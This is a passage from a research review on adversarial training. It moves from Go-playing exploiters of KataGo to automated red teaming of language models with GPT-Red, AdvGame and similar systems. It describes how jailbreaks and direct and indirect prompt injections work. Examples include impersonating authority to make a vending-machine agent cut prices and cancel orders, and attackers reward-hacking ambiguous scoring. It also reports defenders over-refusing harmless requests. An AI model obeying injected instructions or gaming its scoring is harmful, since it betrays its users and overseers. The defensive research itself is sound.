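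Tseng and colleagues trained two exploiters against the December 2023 version of KataGo. The first continued training from earlier cyclic exploiters and won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits. The second started from an early exploiter that did not use the cyclic attack, and it found a new one, the gift attack. In this attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents it from recapturing. The second exploiter won 91% of its games at 512 visits but did much worse when KataGo looked further ahead.

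The developers added positions from both attacks to the training games. By May 2024, the cyclic exploiter's win rate had dropped from 65% to 3% and the gift exploiter's from 91% to zero. After another 293 GPU-days of training, a cyclic exploiter won 56% of its games even at 65,536 visits.

The weakness might also have come from the type of network. Like most Go programs, KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points and might therefore evaluate a large ring incorrectly. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly. At 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best humans but lost 78% of its games to a cyclic exploiter.

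The table compares the cyclic exploiters. Each one below the first row continued from an earlier cyclic exploiter, and the second column counts only its training in the latest run or round:

| Defence | Exploiter's training (GPU-days) | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate at 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,223 | 97% | – |
| Hand-made positions, May 2023 | 1,155 | 47% | – |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% |
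| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 293 | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | 1,005 | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 409 | – | 78% |

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) later combined the two kinds of network. They trained this mixed network and a convolutional one on a million human games. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced the attack's success rate from 70% to 24%. This is promising, but KataGo's developers also stopped the known attack, and a test on fixed games doesn't show how well an exploiter trained against the mixed network would do.

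The KataGo project has also released stronger networks since Tseng and colleagues' tests, including two in March and April 2026. Its list of updates includes neither a new defence against cyclic attacks nor a new test.

### What a league might change

The nine rounds are limited as evidence about leagues mainly because they used a single line of exploiters. Each exploiter continued from the previous one, was never reset, and targeted only the latest defender. AlphaStar's league trained nine exploiters at once, reset them repeatedly, and had six of them play against the whole league.

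Such a league would probably have done better. Three of the nine exploiters, those from rounds 5, 6 and 8, did badly against their targets. If an exploiter gets stuck a third of the time, three independent ones all get stuck only about 4% of the time. Resetting exploiters to a point before the cyclic attack might also have led some of them to the gift attack or to attacks that nobody has found.

Facing many attacks at once might also lead to a better defence. Czempin and Gleave suggest that an agent may find it easier to learn one sound strategy than a separate answer to each of many opponents. Tseng and colleagues propose that PSRO might discover attacks like the cyclic one and train an agent to resist them, but they did not test it.

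On the other hand, the nine rounds already had one of a league's main benefits. The defenders did not forget how to beat earlier exploiters, so forgetting cannot explain why they lost to new ones. Czempin and Gleave also expect a population to help partly because a new exploiter learns in the same way as the training opponents and so will probably resemble one of them. A human or an exploiter with an unusual starting point is less likely to resemble one. In the Street Fighter experiments, a real league still produced agents that lost 94% of their games to new exploiters.

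The compute needed to train exploiters is another obstacle. The exploiters in the nine rounds took 5,114 GPU-days, or about 570 each, while all the repairs together took 282. AlphaStar's main exploiters made at least 130 attempts, by the earlier estimate. Making 130 attempts against KataGo at 570 GPU-days each would take about 74,000 GPU-days, more than three times as much as KataGo's original training. Attempts that began from random play would take more.

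A league would probably have found more of KataGo's weaknesses with these resources. Whether it would have repaired them depends on why the smaller effort failed.

### Searches that stop too soon

Some weaknesses survive because exploiters stop training or get stuck before finding them. The defenders from rounds 5, 6 and 8 seemed robust because their own exploiters rarely beat them at 16 visits or more. But the round 9 exploiter beat all of them, even at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier exploiters had probably settled on the first attack that worked a little and kept refining it. Their failed search looked the same as a successful defence, as it did with the oracle that could not find Scissors.

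An exploiter's progress is also a poor predictor of what it will find later. The original cyclic exploiter improved little for several hundred GPU-days, then abruptly found a strategy that worked even at high visits. A developer who had stopped the run earlier would have thought KataGo much safer than it was. With more training, the separately trained exploiter that reached 4% at 4,096 visits might have made a similar jump or might never have improved.

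But extra time does not always help. After 273 GPU-days, the round 3 exploiter was winning about 75% of its games against a target with 256 visits. The round 5 exploiter trained for 862 GPU-days and never got beyond a target with 32 visits. Several shorter runs may therefore be a better use of computing power than one long run, provided each is long enough to get past the early stage.

The problem can get worse during league training. ROA-Star's developers found that the exploiters in a rebuilt AlphaStar league gradually lost their ability to counter the main agent. But the problem cannot fully explain why KataGo remained vulnerable. In each of the first three rounds, the exploiter beat its target at 256 visits or more and the defender then learned to beat that exploiter, yet the next exploiter still won. Searching longer for weaknesses would have found them sooner, but it would not have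 made each repair cover more attacks.

### Exploiters that start alike

Adding exploiters helps only if they can find different weaknesses. Suppose each training run has a 2% chance of finding a certain weakness. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them miss it is 0.98ⁿ, which is 36% for 50 runs and 1.8% for 200. For a rarer weakness that each run has only a 0.2% chance of finding, the chance that all 200 runs miss it is 67%.

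Runs from the same starting point are not independent. Suppose that the 2% is an average over many possible starting points. From one in ten of them, a run has a 20% chance of finding the weakness, and from the rest it has no chance at all. The chance of missing the weakness then depends on how many starting points the developer uses:

| Starting points, chosen at random | Missed by all of 50 runs | Missed by all of 200 runs |
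|---|---|---|
| One for all runs | 90% | 90% |
| Ten, with equal numbers of runs | 50% | 35% |
| A different one for each run | 36% | 1.8% |

With a single starting point, the developer has a 90% chance of choosing one from which the weakness can't be reached, so going from 50 runs to 200 barely helps. With ten starting points, the same increase lowers the chance of a miss from 50% to 35%. Further runs would hardly lower it more, because there is a 35% chance that none of the ten is suitable. Fifty runs from 50 different starting points do about as well as 200 runs from ten. AlphaStar's main exploiters were closest to the first row, since all the attempts for a race began from the same network.

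The Go exploiters fit this pattern. Counting each round separately, the two teams describe 18 trained exploiters. Fourteen descended from the original cyclic exploiter, and all of them used cyclic attacks. Of the other four, which began without a cyclic attack, two developed one anyway, another found the passing trick, and the last found the gift attack. This contrast is what one would expect if the starting point strongly influences what an exploiter finds, although four is a small number and those exploiters had different targets.

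The gift attack is the clearest example of a weakness that earlier searches missed. After Tseng and colleagues reported it, KataGo's developer checked older networks and found that they also misjudged the positions the attack leads to. So the weakness was probably already present while the exploiters kept finding variants of the cyclic attack.

Starting the exploiter from the target's own network did not work either. Tseng and colleagues tried this once with the original KataGo, and the exploiter's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which time other runs had shown clear progress. This single result suggests that an exploiter can start with excellent general skills and still be badly placed to find a weakness. In Go, the useful starting points were much weaker players.

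Even so, more varied starting points would not have been enough. The final defender, playing at 512 visits, lost to an exploiter that had never trained against any earlier defender and had started without the cyclic attack. The defenders had already practised against the cyclic attack for nine rounds, but this exploiter found a new version of it.

### Too little practice against rare attacks

An agent may fail to repair a known weakness because it rarely meets the attack in training. This was part of the problem with the hand-made positions, which appeared in 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games. The original exploiter's win rate fell sharply only after several hundred million training steps. In the first of the nine rounds, by contrast, the defender played 18% of its games against the same exploiter, and the win rate levelled off after about 16 million steps.

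More practice against the exploiter can make the defender weaker at ordinary play. A game against the exploiter provides half as much training data as a self-play game, because the defender learns only from its own moves, so the 18% of games played against the exploiter supplied about 10% of the data. In trial runs, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go when this share was raised to 20% or more. Even with the chosen mix, the final defender lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still far stronger than any human.

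AlphaStar may have lost some games to uncommon strategies because its main agents seldom met those strategies in training. Too little practice does not explain the results of the nine rounds, because the defenders practiced plenty and learned to beat every exploiter they met. Giving a known attack more weight in training speeds up the repair of the weakness it exploits, but does nothing about an attack that is missing from the training games.

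### Repairs that fit only the example

The most convincing explanation for KataGo's losses is that its repairs were too narrow, so the defenders had to learn to beat each new version of the cyclic attack. The exploiters differed mainly in the group inside the ring, which was small and safe from capture in round 1, very large in round 2, and a compact diamond by the end of round 9. Capturing the inner group before the ring is in danger works against every version. Tseng and colleagues judge that a person who knows how to beat one of these attacks almost certainly knows how to beat them all.

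The exploiter trained against the May 2024 version of KataGo also won 35% of its games against the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits, while the exploiter trained specifically to beat the December version won only 27%. An attack can therefore work well against a defender it was not designed for. This is partial evidence that the defender has trouble with rings in general, and that a newly trained exploiter does not simply find whatever small gap the latest repair has left.

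But the repairs did carry over to other attacks to some extent. At 4,096 visits, the final defender withstood both of the separately trained exploiters. When KataGo's developers added positions from a later cyclic attack to its training, that attack's win rate also fell faster than the original attack's had. At 256 visits, however, a separately trained exploiter learned to beat the final defender sooner than the original exploiter had learned to beat the original KataGo. The defender may therefore have learned to find the right answer by looking ahead, while its network still misjudged the position without search.

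The transformer also lost, so convolutional networks are unlikely to be the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which both sides judge positions the same way. If neither side sees that a ring is in danger, neither learns to attack it, and the games contain few examples from which the network could learn the general rule.

A league would help here only if its exploiters differed in ways that made the general rule easier for the main agent to learn than a separate answer to each exploiter. Many exploiters that build rings of different shapes might do this. The nine rounds were a weak test of this idea because they introduced the shapes a few at a time. A developer could test it more directly by training a defender against several cyclic exploiters at once, then measuring how well it plays against a few others held out of training and against a new exploiter.

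### More strategies than a league can cover

Perhaps no population could be large enough to remove every weakness. Czarnecki and colleagues proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each beats the one before it and the first beats the last. In their proof, each player identifies its strategy by placing stones on its own half of the board in an order that encodes a number of about 1,000 bits. Both players then look up the two numbers in a table that lists the winner, and the loser resigns. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle this long. Players can encode at least 36,000 bits in a ten-minute game of StarCraft II, so the same argument implies an even longer cycle there.

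Nobody would play like this, so the proof gives little indication of how many attacks would trouble a strong agent. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that real games are shaped like a spinning top. Height represents skill, and the width at each height represents how many strategies of similar skill beat one another in cycles. There are many cycles among mediocre strategies and few among the best.

If this is right, a league's task gets easier as its agents improve. In a simplified model, strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose a population of fixed size keeps replacing members with strategies that beat all its current members. It is certain to keep improving if it is at least as large as the largest layer it still has to pass through. In simulations based on real games, small populations kept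 cycling through strategies, but populations above a certain size almost always reached the best ones. Czarnecki and colleagues see AlphaStar's exploiters as an attempt to get this kind of coverage.

The cyclic attack is hard to reconcile with the layered model, as Wang and colleagues point out. The exploiter beats KataGo, KataGo beats ordinary amateurs, and amateurs beat the exploiter. All three would have to be in the same layer, which would then stretch from amateur to superhuman play. Training with a population of agents could not rely on that layer being narrow.

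The evidence for the narrow top also has a gap. For most games, Czarnecki and colleagues compared about 1,000 agents that used standard search methods with different settings. Those agents tried to win or lose in general, and none had trained to beat a particular strong player, so the sample probably didn't include anything like the cyclic exploiter. Czarnecki and colleagues do warn that training algorithms can find very weak strategies that happen to beat their targets, and that cycles may therefore be a bigger problem for trained agents than for people.

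A main agent does not need to have met every strategy if it can learn one rule that covers many of them. Sixteen of the 18 Go exploiters used versions of the cyclic attack, which people can stop with a single rule. So far, KataGo's failure to learn that rule has been a bigger obstacle to fixing its weaknesses than the number of possible strategies. These exploiters may have missed many other kinds of attack, since most of them started from one that was already cyclic. In StarCraft II or Street Fighter, attacks that beat the same agent may have less in common, so a league might need a separate repair for each.

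## Attackers trained alongside language models

Developers of language models now train exploiters too. They call the search for a model's failures red teaming. In one automated form, they train a second language model, the attacker, to do the search. The attacker earns a reward when its text causes a valid failure in the defender, the model under attack. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. The defender corresponds to the main agent in league training because it is the model people will use.

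The attacks fall into two broad groups, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak gets a model to give help that its developer trained it to refuse, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt injection adds instructions to the model's input that conflict with those of the people the model works for. It can come directly from a user who tries to override the developer's rules, or indirectly from an email, web page or file that the model reads during a task. Indirect injections matter most for agents that can send messages, edit files or run programs.

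The largest published project of this kind is GPT-Red, an attacker that OpenAI announced in July 2026. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained the attacker and then used its attacks to train GPT-5.6, the company's newest model at the time.

### Deciding who won

In StarCraft, the software determines who won and allows only legal moves. Nothing does this in a conversation, so the developer has to define winning for each side. A poor definition lets one side win without doing anything useful.

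*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) argues against using a zero-sum game, the simplest choice. In such a game, the attacker can win by making the defender write gibberish, because the defender has then neither helped nor declined safely. In the paper's system, AdvGame, which first appeared in December 2025, the attacker rewrites a request that may be harmful or harmless. The attacker scores when the defender helps with a harmful request or declines a harmless one, and gibberish counts as neither. GPT-Red's games are often not zero-sum either, because a defender can ignore an injected instruction and still fail to complete the user's task, so that neither side succeeds.

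Self-RedTeam, a system from June 2025, uses a single model as both attacker and defender and keeps its main rewards zero-sum. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use the zero-sum form to prove that at a Nash equilibrium no prompt draws an answer that scores worse than a refusal. The proof assumes that a judge scores every answer between −1 and 1, and that a plain refusal scores 0. The defender can always refuse, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. If any prompt drew an answer that scored below 0, the attacker could use that prompt every time and push the average below 0, so the players would not be at equilibrium. But training may stop short of an equilibrium because the attacker cannot find the prompt that works, just as a weak oracle in PSRO could not find Scissors. The guarantee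 also covers only what the judge recognizes as unsafe.

Attacks must also be ones a real adversary could carry out. GPT-Red may change only a single tool response, such as one search result, or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language-model judges check each attack, and attacks that break the rules receive no reward. For jailbreaks, the checks also reject attacks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation, since the answer would give the user nothing new. These checks are necessary because attackers exploit the scoring as readily as they exploit the defender. Some of OpenAI's attackers learned to exploit an ambiguous scoring rule by writing requests for which a reasonable answer counted as a failure.

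The defender can also take a shortcut by refusing everything. To discourage this, half of Self-RedTeam's 26,000 starting requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward if it refuses them. The attacker can win by making a harmless request look dangerous. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026), a study of the AdvGRPO system, gives the defender a separate reward for helpful answers to harmless requests.

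These measures do not always work. Paulus and colleagues tested models on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B originally complied with 98.8% of them, but with only 69.9% after AdvGame training and 72.8% after Self-RedTeam training. Compliance fell by at most six points for Qwen 2.5 7B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba. Liu and colleagues report 93.6% compliance for their own Llama version, so the result may depend heavily on the details of training and judging. Some of the added safety in the Llama models probably comes from refusing more often.

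### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red's games take place inside ordinary tasks, such as browsing, handling email or writing code. OpenAI adapted many of them from tasks it already used to train its models. One round has six steps:

1. **Set-up.** The training program picks a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal for the attacker, such as making the defender send out private data.
2. **Practice.** GPT-Red usually sees the user's latest message and the original text at that place. It drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, reads the response and revises the draft.
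3. **Submission.** GPT-Red submits one final attack. The practice attempts do not count.
4. **Check.** An attack that breaks the rules earns a reward of 0.
5. **Defence.** The defender carries on with its task from the point where it meets the attack.
6. **Update.** Reinforcement learning adjusts both models according to whether the attack reached its goal and whether the defender finished its task.

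The practice step makes each search stronger. Wallace and colleagues tested it with a model that had not been trained as an attacker. Given the same number of tries against the defender, the model succeeded more often when it revised an attack step by step than when it wrote a new one each time.

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5, and its training took about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent production models. It may have begun with some of its target's blind spots, like the ROA-Star exploiters that started from the main agent.

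In smaller experiments on conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to stop an attack, then rose again as the attacker found another. This pattern could come from the attacker and defender returning to strategies they had used before. To check, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, so the attacker had mostly kept its earlier skills.

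They also compared three sources of attacks for training a defender: a frozen model instructed to attack, the same frozen model with the practice tool, and an attacker that kept learning. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out tests of direct prompt injection. Because the frozen models had never trained as attackers, the comparison does not show how much of the benefit came from the learning attacker's skill and how much from its continued adaptation.

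AdvGame provides a similar comparison with numbers. The table gives the share of harmful prompts in three standard test sets that got past a Qwen defender:

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker keeps learning | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the required format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Attacker keeps learning, but the judge scores one answer at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |

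A learning attacker clearly helped on two of the three sets, but how the judge worked made a larger difference. AdvGame's usual judge picks the better of two answers. Paulus and colleagues think this is harder for models to exploit than a score for a single answer.

### One attacker against many defenders

AlphaStar's league set nine exploiters against three main agents. GPT-Red's training instead uses one attacker and a population of defenders. OpenAI chose this arrangement after attackers facing a single defender in preliminary experiments often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

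A made-up example illustrates why more defenders can help. The table gives the success rates of three kinds of attack:

| | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 20% | 10% |
| Attack B | 60% | 80% | 30% |
| Attack C | 40% | 30% | 70% |

An attacker that meets only Defender 1 will always use A. If it meets all three defenders but cannot tell them apart, it will always use B, which has the best average (57%). Only an attacker that can work out which defender it faces has a reason to use all three attacks, which raises its average to 80%. GPT-Red can use the practice tool to identify the defender. However, if some other attack worked 95% of the time against every defender, the attacker would drop A, B and C. The defenders therefore need different weaknesses, however many there are. Wallace and colleagues likewise stress the value of defenders that are robust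 to different types of attack.

As evidence, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many did not transfer, so the attacker had learned to fit its attacks to its target. This experiment does not show how many different attacks the attacker could use against any one defender. They also do not report measurements comparing training with one defender to training with several, so the claim about collapse relies on their description of the preliminary runs.

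A population of defenders also produces a different kind of variety in attacks than a population of exploiters does. Training against many defenders rewards the attacker for having one good attack per defender, but not for finding a second. AlphaStar's main exploiters started over at every reset, whereas GPT-Red needs another attack only when the defender learns to stop the first. Much of GPT-Red's variety therefore has to come from defenders that learn quickly.

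The defenders in GPT-Red's main run came from a set of OpenAI's past models, up to GPT-5.5. These models may share weaknesses, and an attacker that found a shared weakness would have little reason to vary its attacks. Results from AdvGRPO suggest that this could happen even with defenders from different companies. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that their attackers tend to settle on a few ways of framing a request, yet one trained only against OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded with 82% to 93% of harmful requests against models from Microsoft, Meta and Google.

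### Whether co-training keeps attacks varied

Self-RedTeam offers the clearest evidence that a learning defender keeps an attacker from settling on very few tactics. Liu and colleagues trained one attacker against a fixed model and another in self-play, then had a language model sort their attacks into 35 tactics. The fixed-model attacker used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% in self-play. The effective number of tactics, which accounts for how unevenly they were used, was 1.9 for the fixed-model attacker and 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

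A later experiment suggests that co-training may only delay the collapse. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker against a defender that learned after every second attacker update, and another against a frozen defender. The measure of variety is how much the attacks on the same request differ in meaning, relative to those of the untrained attacker:

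| Attacker updates | Learning defender | Frozen defender |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| 24 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Each column comes from one run, and the two runs had already diverged before the defender's first update, so chance may explain part of the gap at 12 updates. The later decline is better established because it also appeared in three more runs with learning defenders in Tava (2026), *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. After 24 updates, the attacks in those runs retained 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 of their variety and had become more successful.

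Tava attributes the narrowing to a reward that counts only success. From the first update onwards, successful attacks resembled one another more than unsuccessful ones did. Attacks most similar to an earlier success also worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those most similar to an earlier failure, and this gap hardly changed when the defender learned. Rewarding success therefore kept leading the attacker back to similar attacks. By the end, more than 80% of the co-trained attacker's attacks began with the same four words. A measure based on overlapping phrases did not detect the change because the rest of the wording still varied.

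The two findings are compatible because Liu and colleagues compared two ways of training, whereas Tava compared each attacker with its own untrained version. Tava's defender learned from only about 12 small adjustments at a time, which may have been too few to make old attacks useless. A defender that adapts faster might delay the narrowing longer.

Changing the attacker's reward is another option. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried to preserve variety by making the attacker's choice of words more random. This helped only slightly at best, and the dominant strategy stayed the same. They suggest rewarding strategies that differ from earlier ones, much as the diversity terms in PSRO do, or training against a more varied pool of defenders. Neither has been tested in AdvGRPO yet.

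### GPT-Red on new targets

OpenAI tested whether GPT-Red could attack systems and settings outside its training. The main test used scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had written indirect prompt injections. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human attackers. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when limited to one attempt, and considerably better with the practice tool. Some of GPT-Red's lead over people therefore comes from practising on the target. Wallace and colleagues also note that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

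In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to get private data out of a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, using ten tasks that were new to GPT-Red. Over three runs each, the two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks.

The most realistic target was an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent by impersonating someone with authority. It achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, getting the agent to order a new item and sell it at that price, and cancelling another customer's order.

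Attacks from GPT-Red's training also worked when OpenAI replayed them against versions of GPT that weren't involved in that training. They succeeded nearly twice as often against some earlier models. OpenAI names only its own models as targets, so these tests are weaker evidence of how well GPT-Red would do against another developer's models.

### Training and testing GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate prompt injections for GPT-5.6's reinforcement learning, so the two models were not trained together. In league terms, GPT-5.6 was the main agent and GPT-Red was a frozen exploiter. OpenAI had trained earlier models on attacks from weaker versions of GPT-Red, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the company's announcement.

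OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, which differ in how far they depart from its training:

| Attack | What was new to GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct prompt injections | Little, since the attacker was the same | 0.05% succeeded |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and attacks in held-out task sets | Harder attacks or new settings | GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
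| GPT-Red in the competition scenarios, with practice | New settings, and attacks aimed at GPT-5.6 | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| People's attacks from the competition | Different attackers, but fixed text | None succeeded |

The second row is the most demanding test with fixed attacks. OpenAI ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held out all agentic coding tasks from training. Up to half of the attacks in a set were still scored as successful against GPT-5.6, although scoring errors may account for some of these. The 0.05% success rate of direct injections is therefore a poor guide to the model's general resistance.

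The improvement was especially large for attacks using text that imitates the model's own reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of these attacks and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. But OpenAI had found this class of attack with an early version of GPT-Red, so the result mainly confirms that training repaired a known weakness. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 kept its general abilities and did not start refusing legitimate requests, so its robustness does not come from refusing everything.

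The human attacks are valuable because they came from outside OpenAI's training method, but the people who wrote them were targeting other models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6. GPT-Red could adjust its attacks, but GPT-5.6 had trained on them. Neither test therefore used an unfamiliar attacker that could adapt to the model. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.6 says that outside testers and expert humans looked for gaps in its safeguards, and that automated searches for widely applicable jailbreaks used more than 700,000 GPU-hours. Those efforts come closer to such a test, although they covered the safeguards as a whole and not just the model's resistance to prompt injection.

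Wallace and colleagues write that "robustness remains far from solved". GPT-Red has had less training on images, jailbreaks and attacks that build up over several messages, and they plan to extend its training in all three areas. New types of attack also keep appearing. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent to another in simulations (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*).

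### Smaller defenders against unfamiliar attackers

AdvGame and Self-RedTeam have both faced attack methods that took no part in their training and could adapt to the finished model. Paulus and colleagues used three. In PAIR and TAP, a language model keeps revising a readable prompt, with TAP exploring several revisions at once. GCG uses the target's internal calculations to search for a string of characters, which is usually unreadable. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which each method succeeded:

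| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |
| Llama, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% |

AdvGame was much more robust to readable attacks, the kind its attacker writes. The two systems were about equally robust to GCG, and roughly a quarter of those attacks worked. Training against a learned attacker therefore seems to help most against attacks similar to that attacker's. This is a stronger result than success on a fixed list of prompts, but Paulus and colleagues were testing their own system against a rival, and their AdvGame version of Llama also refused many harmless requests.

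Liu and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam against PAIR and two other adaptive attack methods. For the same Qwen model, it reduced PAIR's success rate from 30.5% to 18.5%, a larger improvement than Paulus and colleagues found. It helped less against X-Teaming, in which language models plan an attack over a whole conversation. X-Teaming still succeeded 80% of the time against that model, down from 88%, and it succeeded 62% of the time against a smaller model and 66% against a larger one. Self-RedTeam's attacker sends only one message, so its defenders did not train against attacks spread over several messages.

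The evidence for AdvGRPO is weaker on this point, because Bullwinkel and colleagues tested its defender only with standard sets of prompts. The attacker and defender take turns training for ten steps while the other stays frozen. The attacker first trains alone, because a new attacker is so weak that the defender would soon win every time. AlphaStar's exploiters had the same problem after a reset. With the larger of two attackers, the Qwen defender let through 4.7% of harmful prompts in HarmBench, the same share as AdvGame's. On WildJailbreak and DAN it let through 21.2% and 24.0%, more than twice AdvGame's shares. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect the attacker's narrow range left the defender unprepared for other styles of attack.

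Adaptive methods such as PAIR search for a way past the defender separately for each request, so they do not use what worked on one request to attack the next. A new exploiter would, because it would train against the frozen defender over many requests. None of the four projects reports testing its finished defender this way. In Go, repairs to KataGo stopped known exploiters but failed against newly trained ones, so low success rates for familiar attackers are limited evidence that a defender is robust. OpenAI could test GPT-5.6 by freezing it and continuing to train GPT-Red against it, along with attackers that start from other models and do not share GPT-5.5's tendencies.
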